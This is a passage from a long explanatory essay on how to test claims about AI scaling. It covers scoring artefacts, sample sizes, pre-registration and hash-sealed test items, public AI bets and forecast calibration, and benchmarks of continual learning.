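Schaeffer's group found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the curves became smooth. They also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

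Some jumps can still be real. If the 20 steps make up a bank transfer, completing only some of them is useless to the customer, who will experience the change from 1% to 60% as a new ability. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) also found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scoring. A score near zero on an all-or-nothing test is therefore weak evidence that scale isn't working. Testers should also publish a partial-credit score and decide in advance which of the two determines a pass.

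### Scores that fall before they rise

On some tasks larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. A contest in 2022 and 2023 awarded prizes to eleven examples. In one, the model must end a famous saying with an unexpected word. Larger models have memorised the saying better, so they are more likely to finish it the usual way and get the task wrong.

Wei and another group of colleagues soon tested the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times more compute than any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, scores fell with size and then rose again, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling. A plausible reason is that medium-sized models are capable enough to be misled by the trap in a task, and only larger ones can avoid it. A doubter who had extrapolated the decline would have been wrong on more than half of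 the tasks.

Something similar happens with inference compute. Kou and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning lowered accuracy, for example on easy problems or when the prompt contained distracting details. They also asked Qwen3-8B whether a speaker who says "some" believes "not all". Compared with no thinking, 128 tokens raised the share of "not all" readings by 37 percentage points, and 1,024 tokens lowered it by 22. A tester who tried only one thinking budget could have reported either effect, depending on which they chose.

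A falling score may reflect a change in how the model interprets the question rather than a worse understanding of people. Kou and colleagues reran a test from *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026), in which a speaker implies something, such as using "some" to imply "not all", and sometimes takes it back ("I think they all do that now"). Given unlimited thinking, Qwen3-8B recognised only 65% of the implied "not all" meanings, down from 100%, but it noticed when the speaker took the meaning back 94% of the time, up from 46%. The model had moved towards a stricter reading, which is also defensible because "some" is literally true even when "all" is. Testers can check for such a shift by including items on which the new interpretation gives the right answer.

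### Telling a plateau from a slow climb

It is easy to mistake a slow climb for the kind of plateau that would count against the fixed-recipe claim. Consider two formulas for the score, where x is the number of tenfold increases in compute since the smallest model:

levels off: 80 / (1 + e^−(0.72 + 1.14x))

keeps rising: 100 / (1 + e^−(0.20 + 0.53x))

The first can never exceed 80%, and the second approaches 100%. Suppose researchers test the three smallest sizes on 300 items each:

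| Compute | Levels off | Keeps rising | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% | 55.0% | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 69.2% | 67.5% | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 76.2% | 77.9% | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 78.7% | 85.7% | not tested |
| 10,000 | 79.6% | 91.1% | not tested |

Over the tested range, the curves never differ by more than the sampling error, so both fit the data. Two orders of magnitude beyond that range, they are over 11 points apart, and one has reached human-level skill while the other has levelled off.

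The sampling error comes from the limited number of questions. For a true score p on n independent items it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 300 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/300) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true score, so a single score of 80% is compatible with a true score anywhere from roughly 75% to 85%.

Before running the test, researchers should calculate how many items they need. Suppose they want to know whether a model has got past 80%, and its true score is 85%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance (called the power) of detecting the difference. The number of items is

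n = ((1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05)² ≈ 470

With 300 items, the chance of detecting a real 5-point gain drops to about 59%. Comparing two models on separate sets of items takes about 900 items per model. Giving both models the same items usually reduces the number needed.

Showing that progress has stopped takes even more items, because a test can fail to detect a rise that occurred. The tester has to name a margin that counts as no change and show that the score lies inside it. Showing that a score is within 3 points of 80% takes about 1,500 items, with the usual 5% error rate and 80% power. Kou and colleagues set a 3-point margin for changes on one group of their questions, and only 2 of 42 models met it. They judged another set, with 95 items, too small to establish this.

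Adding test items can't always replace training a larger model. At 100 units of compute, the two curves differ by 1.7 points. Telling them apart there would take several thousand items, and slightly different formulas might still fit both. Another tenfold increase in compute would widen the gap to 7 points, about three times the sampling error at 300 items. That is the better experiment if the budget allows it. Otherwise, researchers should report that the data can't distinguish a ceiling from a slow climb.

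### The 80% ceiling on implied meaning

In 2022, Marcus took the first version of Ruis's study as a warning sign. Nando de Freitas, a DeepMind researcher, had declared in May that "the game is over" and only scale remained. Marcus answered that the best model understood implied meanings just 80.6% of the time and that size made little difference for most models. He wrote that if performance levelled off at 80% on even one important task like this, it "might spell game over for scaling".

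He was right about the logic, but 80.6% was only the best model's score at the time, and nobody had shown it was a ceiling. With 600 items, the sampling error was 1.6 points. The average person scored 86.2%, just 5.6 points higher than the model.

One could easily have inferred a ceiling from the OpenAI ladder. Its four scores rose by 8.0, 4.5 and 3.3 points, and if the gains kept shrinking at the average rate, the scores would level off at about 78%. But this estimate is very unreliable, because different wordings of the prompt moved individual scores by 2 to 6 points and the steps in size are unknown.

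The optimistic extrapolation was no better. Ruis and colleagues drew a straight line through the scores of GPT-3's two largest versions and estimated that GPT-3 would match people at 642 billion parameters. A straight line assumes that each added billion parameters raises the score by the same amount. Scores usually come closer to rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. On that assumption, the same data give an estimate of roughly a million billion parameters. For Cohere's fine-tuned model, the two methods give 125 billion and about 1.5 trillion.

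Later results were less favourable to Marcus than he expected, though they were also weaker evidence for pure scaling than his opponents might suppose. In the later version of the study, GPT-4 scored 82.3% with one worked example, which is within sampling error of the old record. When the prompt showed it how to reason step by step, it reached 86.5% and matched the average person. *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (2024) used dialogue from a Chinese sitcom and found no significant difference between GPT-4, at 94.0%, and people, at 93.1%. By 2026 Qwen3-8B was scoring about 80% on Ruis's questions in non-thinking mode, while GPT-3, which is 22 times larger, had scored 57.7%. Those questions had been public for years by then, so contamination may explain part of the improvement.

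People still outscore models on harder tests. On 144 short invented dialogues written for a study by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, the best model, GPT-5.4 with thinking, scored 81% and people scored 91%. On 50 dialogues taken from real telephone conversations, the best model scored 60% and people 78%. Marcus could fairly say that the difficulty has moved to harder tests rather than disappeared. But with 50 items, the model's score has a sampling error of 7 points, and people and models did different tasks. Five people rated each statement on a seven-point scale and the researchers averaged their ratings, which removes individual mistakes, while each model had to choose between true and false. The study also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

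The record therefore contradicts the 80% ceiling on the test that Marcus cited, and it supports the open-recipe claim for simple implied meanings but not the fixed-recipe claim. No plain text predictor in Ruis's study scored above 69% with up to five examples, and the models that did better had been fine-tuned or used step-by-step reasoning. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) likewise found that scores on a graded test of implied meaning rose with each stage of training after pretraining, though base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters already averaged about 6 out of 10.

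Ruis's group thought that pretraining alone might be enough at a much larger scale. To test this, a developer would have to give base models of increasing scale, up to its largest, the same few examples and the same set of about 1,500 newly written exchanges. If the scores stayed within 3 points of each other over a hundredfold increase in compute, and well below human scores on the same exchanges, that would be the plateau Marcus thought he saw in 2022.

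## Registering a test so that both sides accept the result

Anyone who runs that experiment on implied meaning has to choose the prompts, the margin and the people to compare with the models. If they choose after seeing the scores, they can produce a plateau or avoid one without writing anything false. Pre-registration means publishing these choices, together with the hypothesis and the pass mark, before anyone knows the results.

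Heart disease trials illustrate how registration can affect results. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. From about 2000 researchers had to name that outcome in a public register beforehand, and only 2 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on it. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other measure, which the researchers could have presented as the main result if they hadn't registered. Other things about trials also changed around 2000, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

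### What is harder with AI

A company can update a model halfway through a test, so the registration should name a dated version. The tester should also finish quickly and repeat some early items at the end to see whether the answers have changed.

A claim about 2029 concerns a model that nobody has built yet, whereas medical researchers register trials of drugs they already have. The registration can therefore only give a rule for choosing the model, and developers have years to practise on anything public. One way to avoid this is to register a program that generates the test items and keep the program secret. The tester then takes the program's random starting number from a public lottery drawn after the model's release, so that nobody, including the tester, can know the items in advance. With a commercial model, the items stay secret only until the test.

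AI tests are also quick. A heart trial takes years, but someone can run a test on twenty existing models in an afternoon and register it afterward, already knowing the result. Counting only results from models released after the registration date prevents this.

### What to write down

| Part | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Statement | The full sentence, with every blank filled, and the version of the scaling claim it tests |
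| Items | The sealed items, or the rule for generating them |
| Eligible models | A rule such as "any model on public sale on the test date", and whether a developer that has seen the items is excluded |
| Harness | The software version, tools, memory, number of attempts and spending limit |
| Pass mark | The score required, and the people it is based on |
| Analysis | How to calculate the score, and what to do about crashes, refusals and faulty items |
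| Date | The day of the test, the deadline for appeals, and what would void the result |
| Judge | Named people, with substitutes, and their powers when the wording is unclear |
| Conclusions | What each side will believe after each possible outcome |

The conclusions are easy to leave out, because neither side enjoys writing down what would embarrass it. Simple arithmetic keeps them honest:

belief now = P(pass) × belief after a pass + P(failure) × belief after a failure

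Suppose a believer is 70% confident in the claim and gives the model a 60% chance of passing. If they say a pass would raise their confidence to 85%, then a failure must lower it to 47.5%. If they write "no change" for a failure, they contradict their own numbers, and the doubter can point this out before the test.

### Sealing the items

Both sides need proof that the tester didn't swap the items after seeing how the model did. A cryptographic hash can provide it without revealing the items. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, and the slightest change to the file gives a completely different string. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3.

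1. The tester puts the items, answers and scoring program into one file and adds a long random string. Without that string, an outsider could guess a short file's contents and check each guess against the hash.
2. The tester calculates the file's hash and publishes it somewhere that records the date.
3. After the test, the tester publishes the file. Anyone can calculate its hash again, and if the two match, the file hasn't changed.

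To cheat, the tester would have to prepare two different files with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2^128 attempts, a number with 39 digits. If the tester publishes a separate hash for every item, people can inspect the used items while the rest stay sealed.

A matching hash doesn't show who has seen the items, whether they are any good, or whether the tester sealed more than one test. Someone who published the hashes of three tests could open only the one with the most convenient result, so the registration should include the number of sealed tests. The date needs evidence as well. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, describes the hashes and timestamps kept in the project's own repository as "local records, not a third-party registry". The owner of a repository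 can alter its dates much more easily than those in a public registry that somebody else runs.

### FrontierMath and the people who had the answers

A dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about who held the problems and solutions. Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024 and kept nearly all the problems private. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January it emerged that OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known OpenAI was involved.

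Epoch said its contract had prevented it from speaking earlier, and apologised for not insisting on more openness. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing 50 more whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it the following April. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more inference compute or a different selection of problems in its own test.

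None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the answers. But outsiders can't audit a verbal promise, and a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by using it to choose between two versions of a model. Laboratories will probably have to pay for some expensive tests, since few others can. They could pay through an intermediary that discloses the funding from the start, including to the question writers, and gives no developer the test items.

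### Five pictures

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and a commenter called Vitor made one of the best-documented bets on AI progress in June 2022. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw every object in a description but often combined them wrongly, such as by putting lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt asked for it on a fox. Alexander expected better models to fix this soon, while Vitor thought solving it would be about as hard as building general intelligence.

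Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* gives the terms of a bet on AI image generation. On 1 June 2025, the bettors would give the best image model five fixed prompts and generate ten pictures for each. One prompt described an oil painting in which a factory is the setting and a man looks at a cat with a top hat on. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was "correct in every particular". He could choose the model, and Gwern would settle disagreements.

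In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had already won, with Google's Imagen. Imagen would not generate people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he counted one robot as a farmer because it wore a hat. His readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had ten of its workers judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture, and five accepted the best llama, which was supposed to have a bell on its tail. Nobody saw a farmer or thought the robot was in a cathedral. Surge also asked workers to guess the prompts from the pictures alone, which is a good check because they couldn't look for what they expected to find. Nobody guessed that the bell was on the llama's tail. Alexander withdrew his claim after these results.

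The rest of this account comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, except for one score, which comes from *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI's workers | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
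| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | LessWrong user | 4 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, then Gwern | 5 |

In Scott Alexander's bet on image models, the judge mattered almost as much as the model until the pictures became good enough that nobody could dispute the result. Even forecasters found it hard to allow for the judge's influence. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), a question on a forecasting site, shows a 90% forecast that Surge's founder would declare a win for Alexander by the end of 2023, but he didn't declare one.

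Much of the wording was good. It specified the prompts, the number of attempts, a pass mark, a date and a named judge, which is more than most disputes about AI specify. The fixed date also meant that Alexander still had a chance to win after his mistake. Gwern had publicly taken one side of the scaling debate, but by the end he only had to judge whether a ball under yellowish light was red.

The rule about ten pictures was too generous. A model that draws each scene correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and so about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. Vitor wrote in a comment on Marcus's blog that he noticed this soon after agreeing to the terms but thought it would be wrong to back out.

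The wording also left open what a win would mean. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won but denied that the win showed image models had mastered composition. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them, and five is a very small sample. GPT-4o also failed four times in a row on a new prompt that included a one-armed person and a three-headed bear. Marcus is right that the win doesn't establish mastery. The terms also didn't mention scale, and GPT-4o generates images inside the language model, whereas DALL-E 2 was a separate system of a different design, so the result fits the open-recipe claim but is no evidence for the fixed-recipe claim.

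Marcus then predicted that failures like these would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This has the same weakness as Chollet's "residual gap", because a search that finds nothing never proves that nothing is there. But Marcus mentions finding half a dozen failures in under an hour. His prediction would be testable if he made that the standard and gave whoever searches in 2027 the same hour.

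### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus has a larger bet running with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, list ten tasks. A system should be able to:

- follow a film it has never seen, and answer questions about the plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
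- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without inventing cases
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- turn mathematical proofs into a form that software can check

If AI can do eight of these tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. These odds make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% confident, which is more precise than calling him "bullish". But the money is a weaker incentive than it looks, because both men promised to donate their share whoever wins.

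They specified several things that most bets omit. A task counts as passed if somebody could get AI to do it with about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work, so AI doesn't fail merely because no company bothered to try. The tasks also mustn't need ten completely separate systems. They agreed in writing that passing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but didn't say what seven would mean.

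The word "calibre" will cause trouble. Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win, so he needs at least one of the books, the screenplays or the discoveries, and all three depend on that word. When the two sides published the bet, they hadn't chosen the judges who will interpret it. The mathematics task shows how to repair vague wording. It originally covered "arbitrary" proofs, but after a mathematician objected, they changed it to 20 papers from different areas and required the AI to succeed on all of them. They still left a limit on background reading "TBA".

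Early forecasts favoured Marcus, with Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* giving him an 83% chance of winning in January 2025. A year later, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". *2025 in AI predictions*, which scores other people's forecasts, agreed and said AI could perhaps pass one task, reading comprehension.

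With thirteen months to go, those counts are out of date. The ARC-AGI-3 results are relevant to the video-game task, although "almost any new video game" covers far more than small grid puzzles. OpenAI's Lean version of its local smoothing proof is relevant to the mathematics task. The hardest case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved in November. Few mathematical discoveries could be more famous, but the bet also requires "little or no human involvement". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and that nobody has yet drawn new techniques from the proof's 250,000 pages. If that is accurate, the proof fails the requirement on human involvement and arguably the requirement that the discovery be "paradigm-shifting".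 Brundage could look for another discovery that needed less help, and the judges would then have to decide how much human involvement counts as "little".

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt made a bet with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, giving three-to-one odds that by 2030 no AI would independently write a number theory paper good enough for *Annals of Mathematics*. Litt himself was the judge. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he conceded in August 2026, before any AI had written such a paper, because he thought one would very soon. His honesty made up for the conflict of interest, but people registering a test can't count on having such an honest judge. Litt also said he had wrongly assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, and had found that the models do excellent work in only a small part of mathematics.

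### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and he has scored them every January since. Each has one or more of three labels: NET ("no earlier than" a year), BY (by a year) and NIML ("not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050). In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he has never changed the original wording or dates, only his comments beside them.

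A "no earlier than" (NET) date on its own is a weak commitment. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. Their share was below 8.5% in 2025, so he was right, but a NET date of 2022 or 2026 would also have been right. Adding a "by" date is riskier. Brooks expected space tourists to be making short flights more than once a week no earlier than 2022 and by 2026, and he now admits that the 2026 date was too optimistic. For dexterous robot hands he gives "NET 2030" and "BY 2040 (I hope!)". Those dates are easier to score than a description like "pathetic", but he would still have to define "dexterous" and "generally available".

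In August 2026, Brooks marked seven more of his predictions as settled, some of them 18 months early (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). That left 19 open, including five labeled "not in my lifetime" (NIML). The early calls look safe. For example, he predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and Waymo, the leading company, was aiming for ten cities in 2026. But Alexander also thought his early call was safe, and Brooks has no outside judge to overrule him.

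Brooks is less consistent about what "driverless" means. For his 50-city prediction, he now counts taxis that people can help remotely, which makes the forecast easier to refute, though by then it was unlikely to fail. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they like, even in part of one city, before 2032. On an ordinary reading, Waymo already does this. Brooks keeps the prediction open, arguing that Waymo hasn't delivered what companies promised because its staff can still tell a car what to do when its software can't resolve a situation. He calls this kind of adjustment "hemming and hawing", and his description of Waymo is fair, but he introduced the label seven years after making the predictions. If he had set a limit on remote interventions per thousand miles in 2018, it would have settled both cases.

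Brooks will face a similar decision in his next scorecard. He predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any US home, and in August he wrote that nobody had. A month later Figure announced its trial in 30 rented homes.

### Who was calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated if things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. This matters for registering a test, because both sides must estimate the chance of a pass. On 24 October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives these examples:

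| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

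Superforecasters, who have the best records on political questions, were the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's figures for the first two rows were higher than most people's. Of his five forecasts with ranges, three were on course to fall inside the range, and the other two were far too low. He says he set his estimates halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it.

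Five forecasts are too few to establish anyone's calibration, especially since one change in the pace of progress would affect them all. The choice of forecasts also matters. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that most of the predictions about 2025 that it scored were too optimistic, and notes that people who make bold public predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. This is compatible with Todd's result, because Todd looked mostly at numerical questions put to panels, while many of the failed predictions were that something like general intelligence would arrive within a year.

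Marking forecasts only as right or wrong can also mislead. One forecaster in that collection gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The forecaster missed by nine months and the researchers by 28 years, but a right-or-wrong score would so far count only the forecaster's miss.

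*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) makes calibration easier to check by predicting two tasks in each of five fields, an easier one rated about 80% likely by the end of the year and a harder one rated about 20%. If the forecasts are calibrated, roughly four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be achieved. However, two AI models did much of the scoring in August, and a registration for a disputed test shouldn't let AI systems judge AI systems unless people check their verdicts.

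Todd's results give doubters a reason to raise the probability they assign to a pass, but the results aren't evidence about whether scale was responsible, because none of these forecasts specified a cause.

### A registered prediction about smooth scaling

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models give emotional support, using other models as judges. They registered a prediction that models would get smoothly better at matching the user's emotional tone as model size increased, following a power law, and specified that a sudden break between neighbouring sizes would falsify it. They then found large jumps in all four model families and reported the prediction as "definitively falsified".

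Reporting this so plainly is admirable, but the criterion was a poor one. They measured each jump by Cliff's delta, which compares every score of the larger model with every score of the smaller one:

δ = share of pairs the larger model wins − share it loses

The largest jumps ranged from 0.53 to 0.91, and they counted anything above 0.5 as a break. But delta measures how consistently one model beats another, not by how much. If the smaller model scored 7.0 in every conversation and the larger one 7.2, delta would be 1, the maximum, even if the curve were smooth. Their clearest series also had only three sizes, and they acknowledge that fitting a curve with a break needs at least five. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether the skill improves smoothly. Simulating smooth curves beforehand would have exposed the problem by showing how often the criterion wrongly rejects them.

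The researchers kept the registration themselves, without an outside registry, but it still did some good. They had also predicted where a different skill, knowing when not to give advice, would suddenly appear, and that prediction failed in all four model families. When they found jumps elsewhere in the data, they labelled them exploratory instead of claiming to have predicted them.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) covers 466 small training runs and sets a harder task, forecasting when a skill will appear in each run. The researchers publicly registered every version of the forecasting method before the data existed. Four of the conditions for abandoning an idea were met, and one method that had looked spectacular at first failed its registered confirmation. Seeing these failures gives readers more reason to trust the forecasts that held up.

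A registration also has to separate a failed prediction from a failed test. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), a paper about detecting hardware errors, reports that three of five predictions about scaling failed and that another was untestable because the harness couldn't measure it. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. The researchers decide whether a run was valid before they decide whether it supports the hypothesis, and a valid run that misses any of 27 criteria gets the fixed label "not supported". Three of the paper's runs timed out while a program was checking timestamps, before the program had read any of the material under test. Without a rule for such faults, each side would be tempted to call a run invalid when it disliked the result.

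### Working with an opponent

Doubters had no part in Huang's registration, and someone who expected sudden jumps might have spotted the problem with delta. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted a method called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design the study together. In 2001 he, Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig published rules for it, including these:

- Each side says beforehand which results would change its mind, at least somewhat, and how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. A neutral arbiter keeps the record.
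- Both accept that the first study will probably be inconclusive, and each may propose another.
- The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
- Everyone agrees in advance to put their name to the paper.

The second rule exists because the losing side nearly always thinks of a flaw in the test afterwards. In a test of scaling, the parties should also limit the number of extra rounds, or the loser can keep asking for a larger model.

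Kahneman later used the method on a question similar to the one about plateaus. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data, with Mellers as arbiter, and published the result in 2023. Happiness kept rising with income for most people, but levelled off at about $100,000 among roughly the least happy fifth. Most people had given the happiest answers to Kahneman and Deaton's questions, so the survey could detect misery but couldn't distinguish happy people from very happy ones.

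A test of scaling could show skill levelling off on one kind of item and rising on the rest. People who believe that scale alone produces general intelligence and people who doubt it could then each cite the results that suit them. To prevent this, both sides should register before the test which groups of items they will report separately, and what a plateau in only one group would mean for the claim.

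## A specimen test: learning a new job from limited experience

A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so whatever it picks up in a conversation is gone when the conversation ends. People go on learning at work for years and keep much of what they learn. Researchers call this ability continual learning and, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, often name it first when asked what AI still lacks. A related measure, sample efficiency, is how much skill a learner gets from a given number of examples.

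The doubters claim that models don't learn lastingly or efficiently from experience after training, and that making them larger won't change this. Recent results may already have made part of this claim outdated, so a test has to target the rest.

### The claim and the replies to it

In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sutskever later agreed. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and companies are wasting money on practice environments for Excel and web browsers, or they won't, and general AI isn't imminent. This claim is nearly testable, but it needs a specific date in place of "soon".

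Sutton wants a different learning method. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he considers language models about a quarter of intelligence and has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. The usual obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. Sutton calls it "totally curable" by changing the training algorithm.

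Believers have three replies. The first is that a model only needs a long enough context window, which is the text it can take in at once. Patel states this reply fairly in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep all six months in its context. He objects to the amount of memory this would take. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, so a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes. Its parameters hold only 0.075 bits for every token of training text, about 35 million times less. Patel acknowledges that researchers are working on ways to compress the context.

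The second reply is that models can write notes. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and expected that by 2027 better context management would feel like rapid adaptation. Patel doubts that notes can convey a skill, and imagines a series of students who each try the saxophone once and leave written advice for the next. The analogy is convincing for the saxophone, but much office work consists of rules that people can write down.

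The third reply is retraining. A developer can take a model with a long work session in its context and train a fresh copy, without that context, to make the same predictions. Patel thinks this may work, so he isn't claiming the problem can't be solved. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

### The efficiency gap and what size can do about it

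Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast) that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. Driving shows a similar gap. A reporter at Transformer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence, while Waymo's cars have driven over 200 million miles.

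These comparisons exaggerate the gap, because the learner driver also had years of experience with moving objects. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed how much such experience matters by disguising the ladders, monsters and other familiar objects in a simple video game. People finished the original in under two minutes but took over 20 minutes with the disguised version. Patel's best answer is that models still need very many examples for each additional skill, even after training on most of the internet.

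Would larger models close the gap? Hoffmann's formula for loss, which has one term for parameters and another for data, gives an estimate. When a developer divides compute between the two in the best way, the parameter term is β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the parameter term altogether, and could therefore reach the same loss with less data by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

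Hoffmann's group estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which makes the saving about 8.5-fold. Patel rounds it to ten. Both figures are far smaller than the 50,000-fold gap. If the formula can be extrapolated that far, this is a strong argument that enlarging a text predictor won't make its training as efficient as a person's learning. The argument doesn't apply to learning within a conversation, which is far more efficient and may improve with size.

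*How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt. It compares three generations of GR00T, a family of robot-control models, each with more parameters and pretraining data than the last. On three groups of tasks, the oldest model succeeded 36% to 47% of the time after 25 demonstrations, while the two newer ones succeeded 4.5% to 27.5% of the time. With all the demonstrations, the three models' success rates were within a few points of each other. This shows that a generally better model can learn new tasks more slowly, though it doesn't isolate the effect of scale because the models differ in more than size.

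### What the newest tests have measured

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists five benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 that test whether AI agents use earlier experience. The main difficulty is that a strong model can score well without learning anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running every system twice, with and without its memory of earlier tasks, and calculating

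gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

In one task, the system answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names, and halfway through somebody reorganises the database. A system that learns needs fewer and fewer queries per question until the change, and then has to discard what no longer applies.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best gain across six kinds of task, 25.4% of the possible improvement, when the full record of its work was in context. Its gain was 18.2% when it relied on a notepad instead. This supports the reply about long context more than the one about notes, though 25.4% is still a small gain. None of the systems tested updates its parameters.

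*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that comes closest to overturning the doubters' claim. It uses 20 invented text games with hidden and often absurd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. The models and between 21 and 30 college students played each game for five or ten rounds. A perfect score is roughly 100.

| Player | Best round | Average round | Rise from early to late rounds |
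|---|---|---|---|
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
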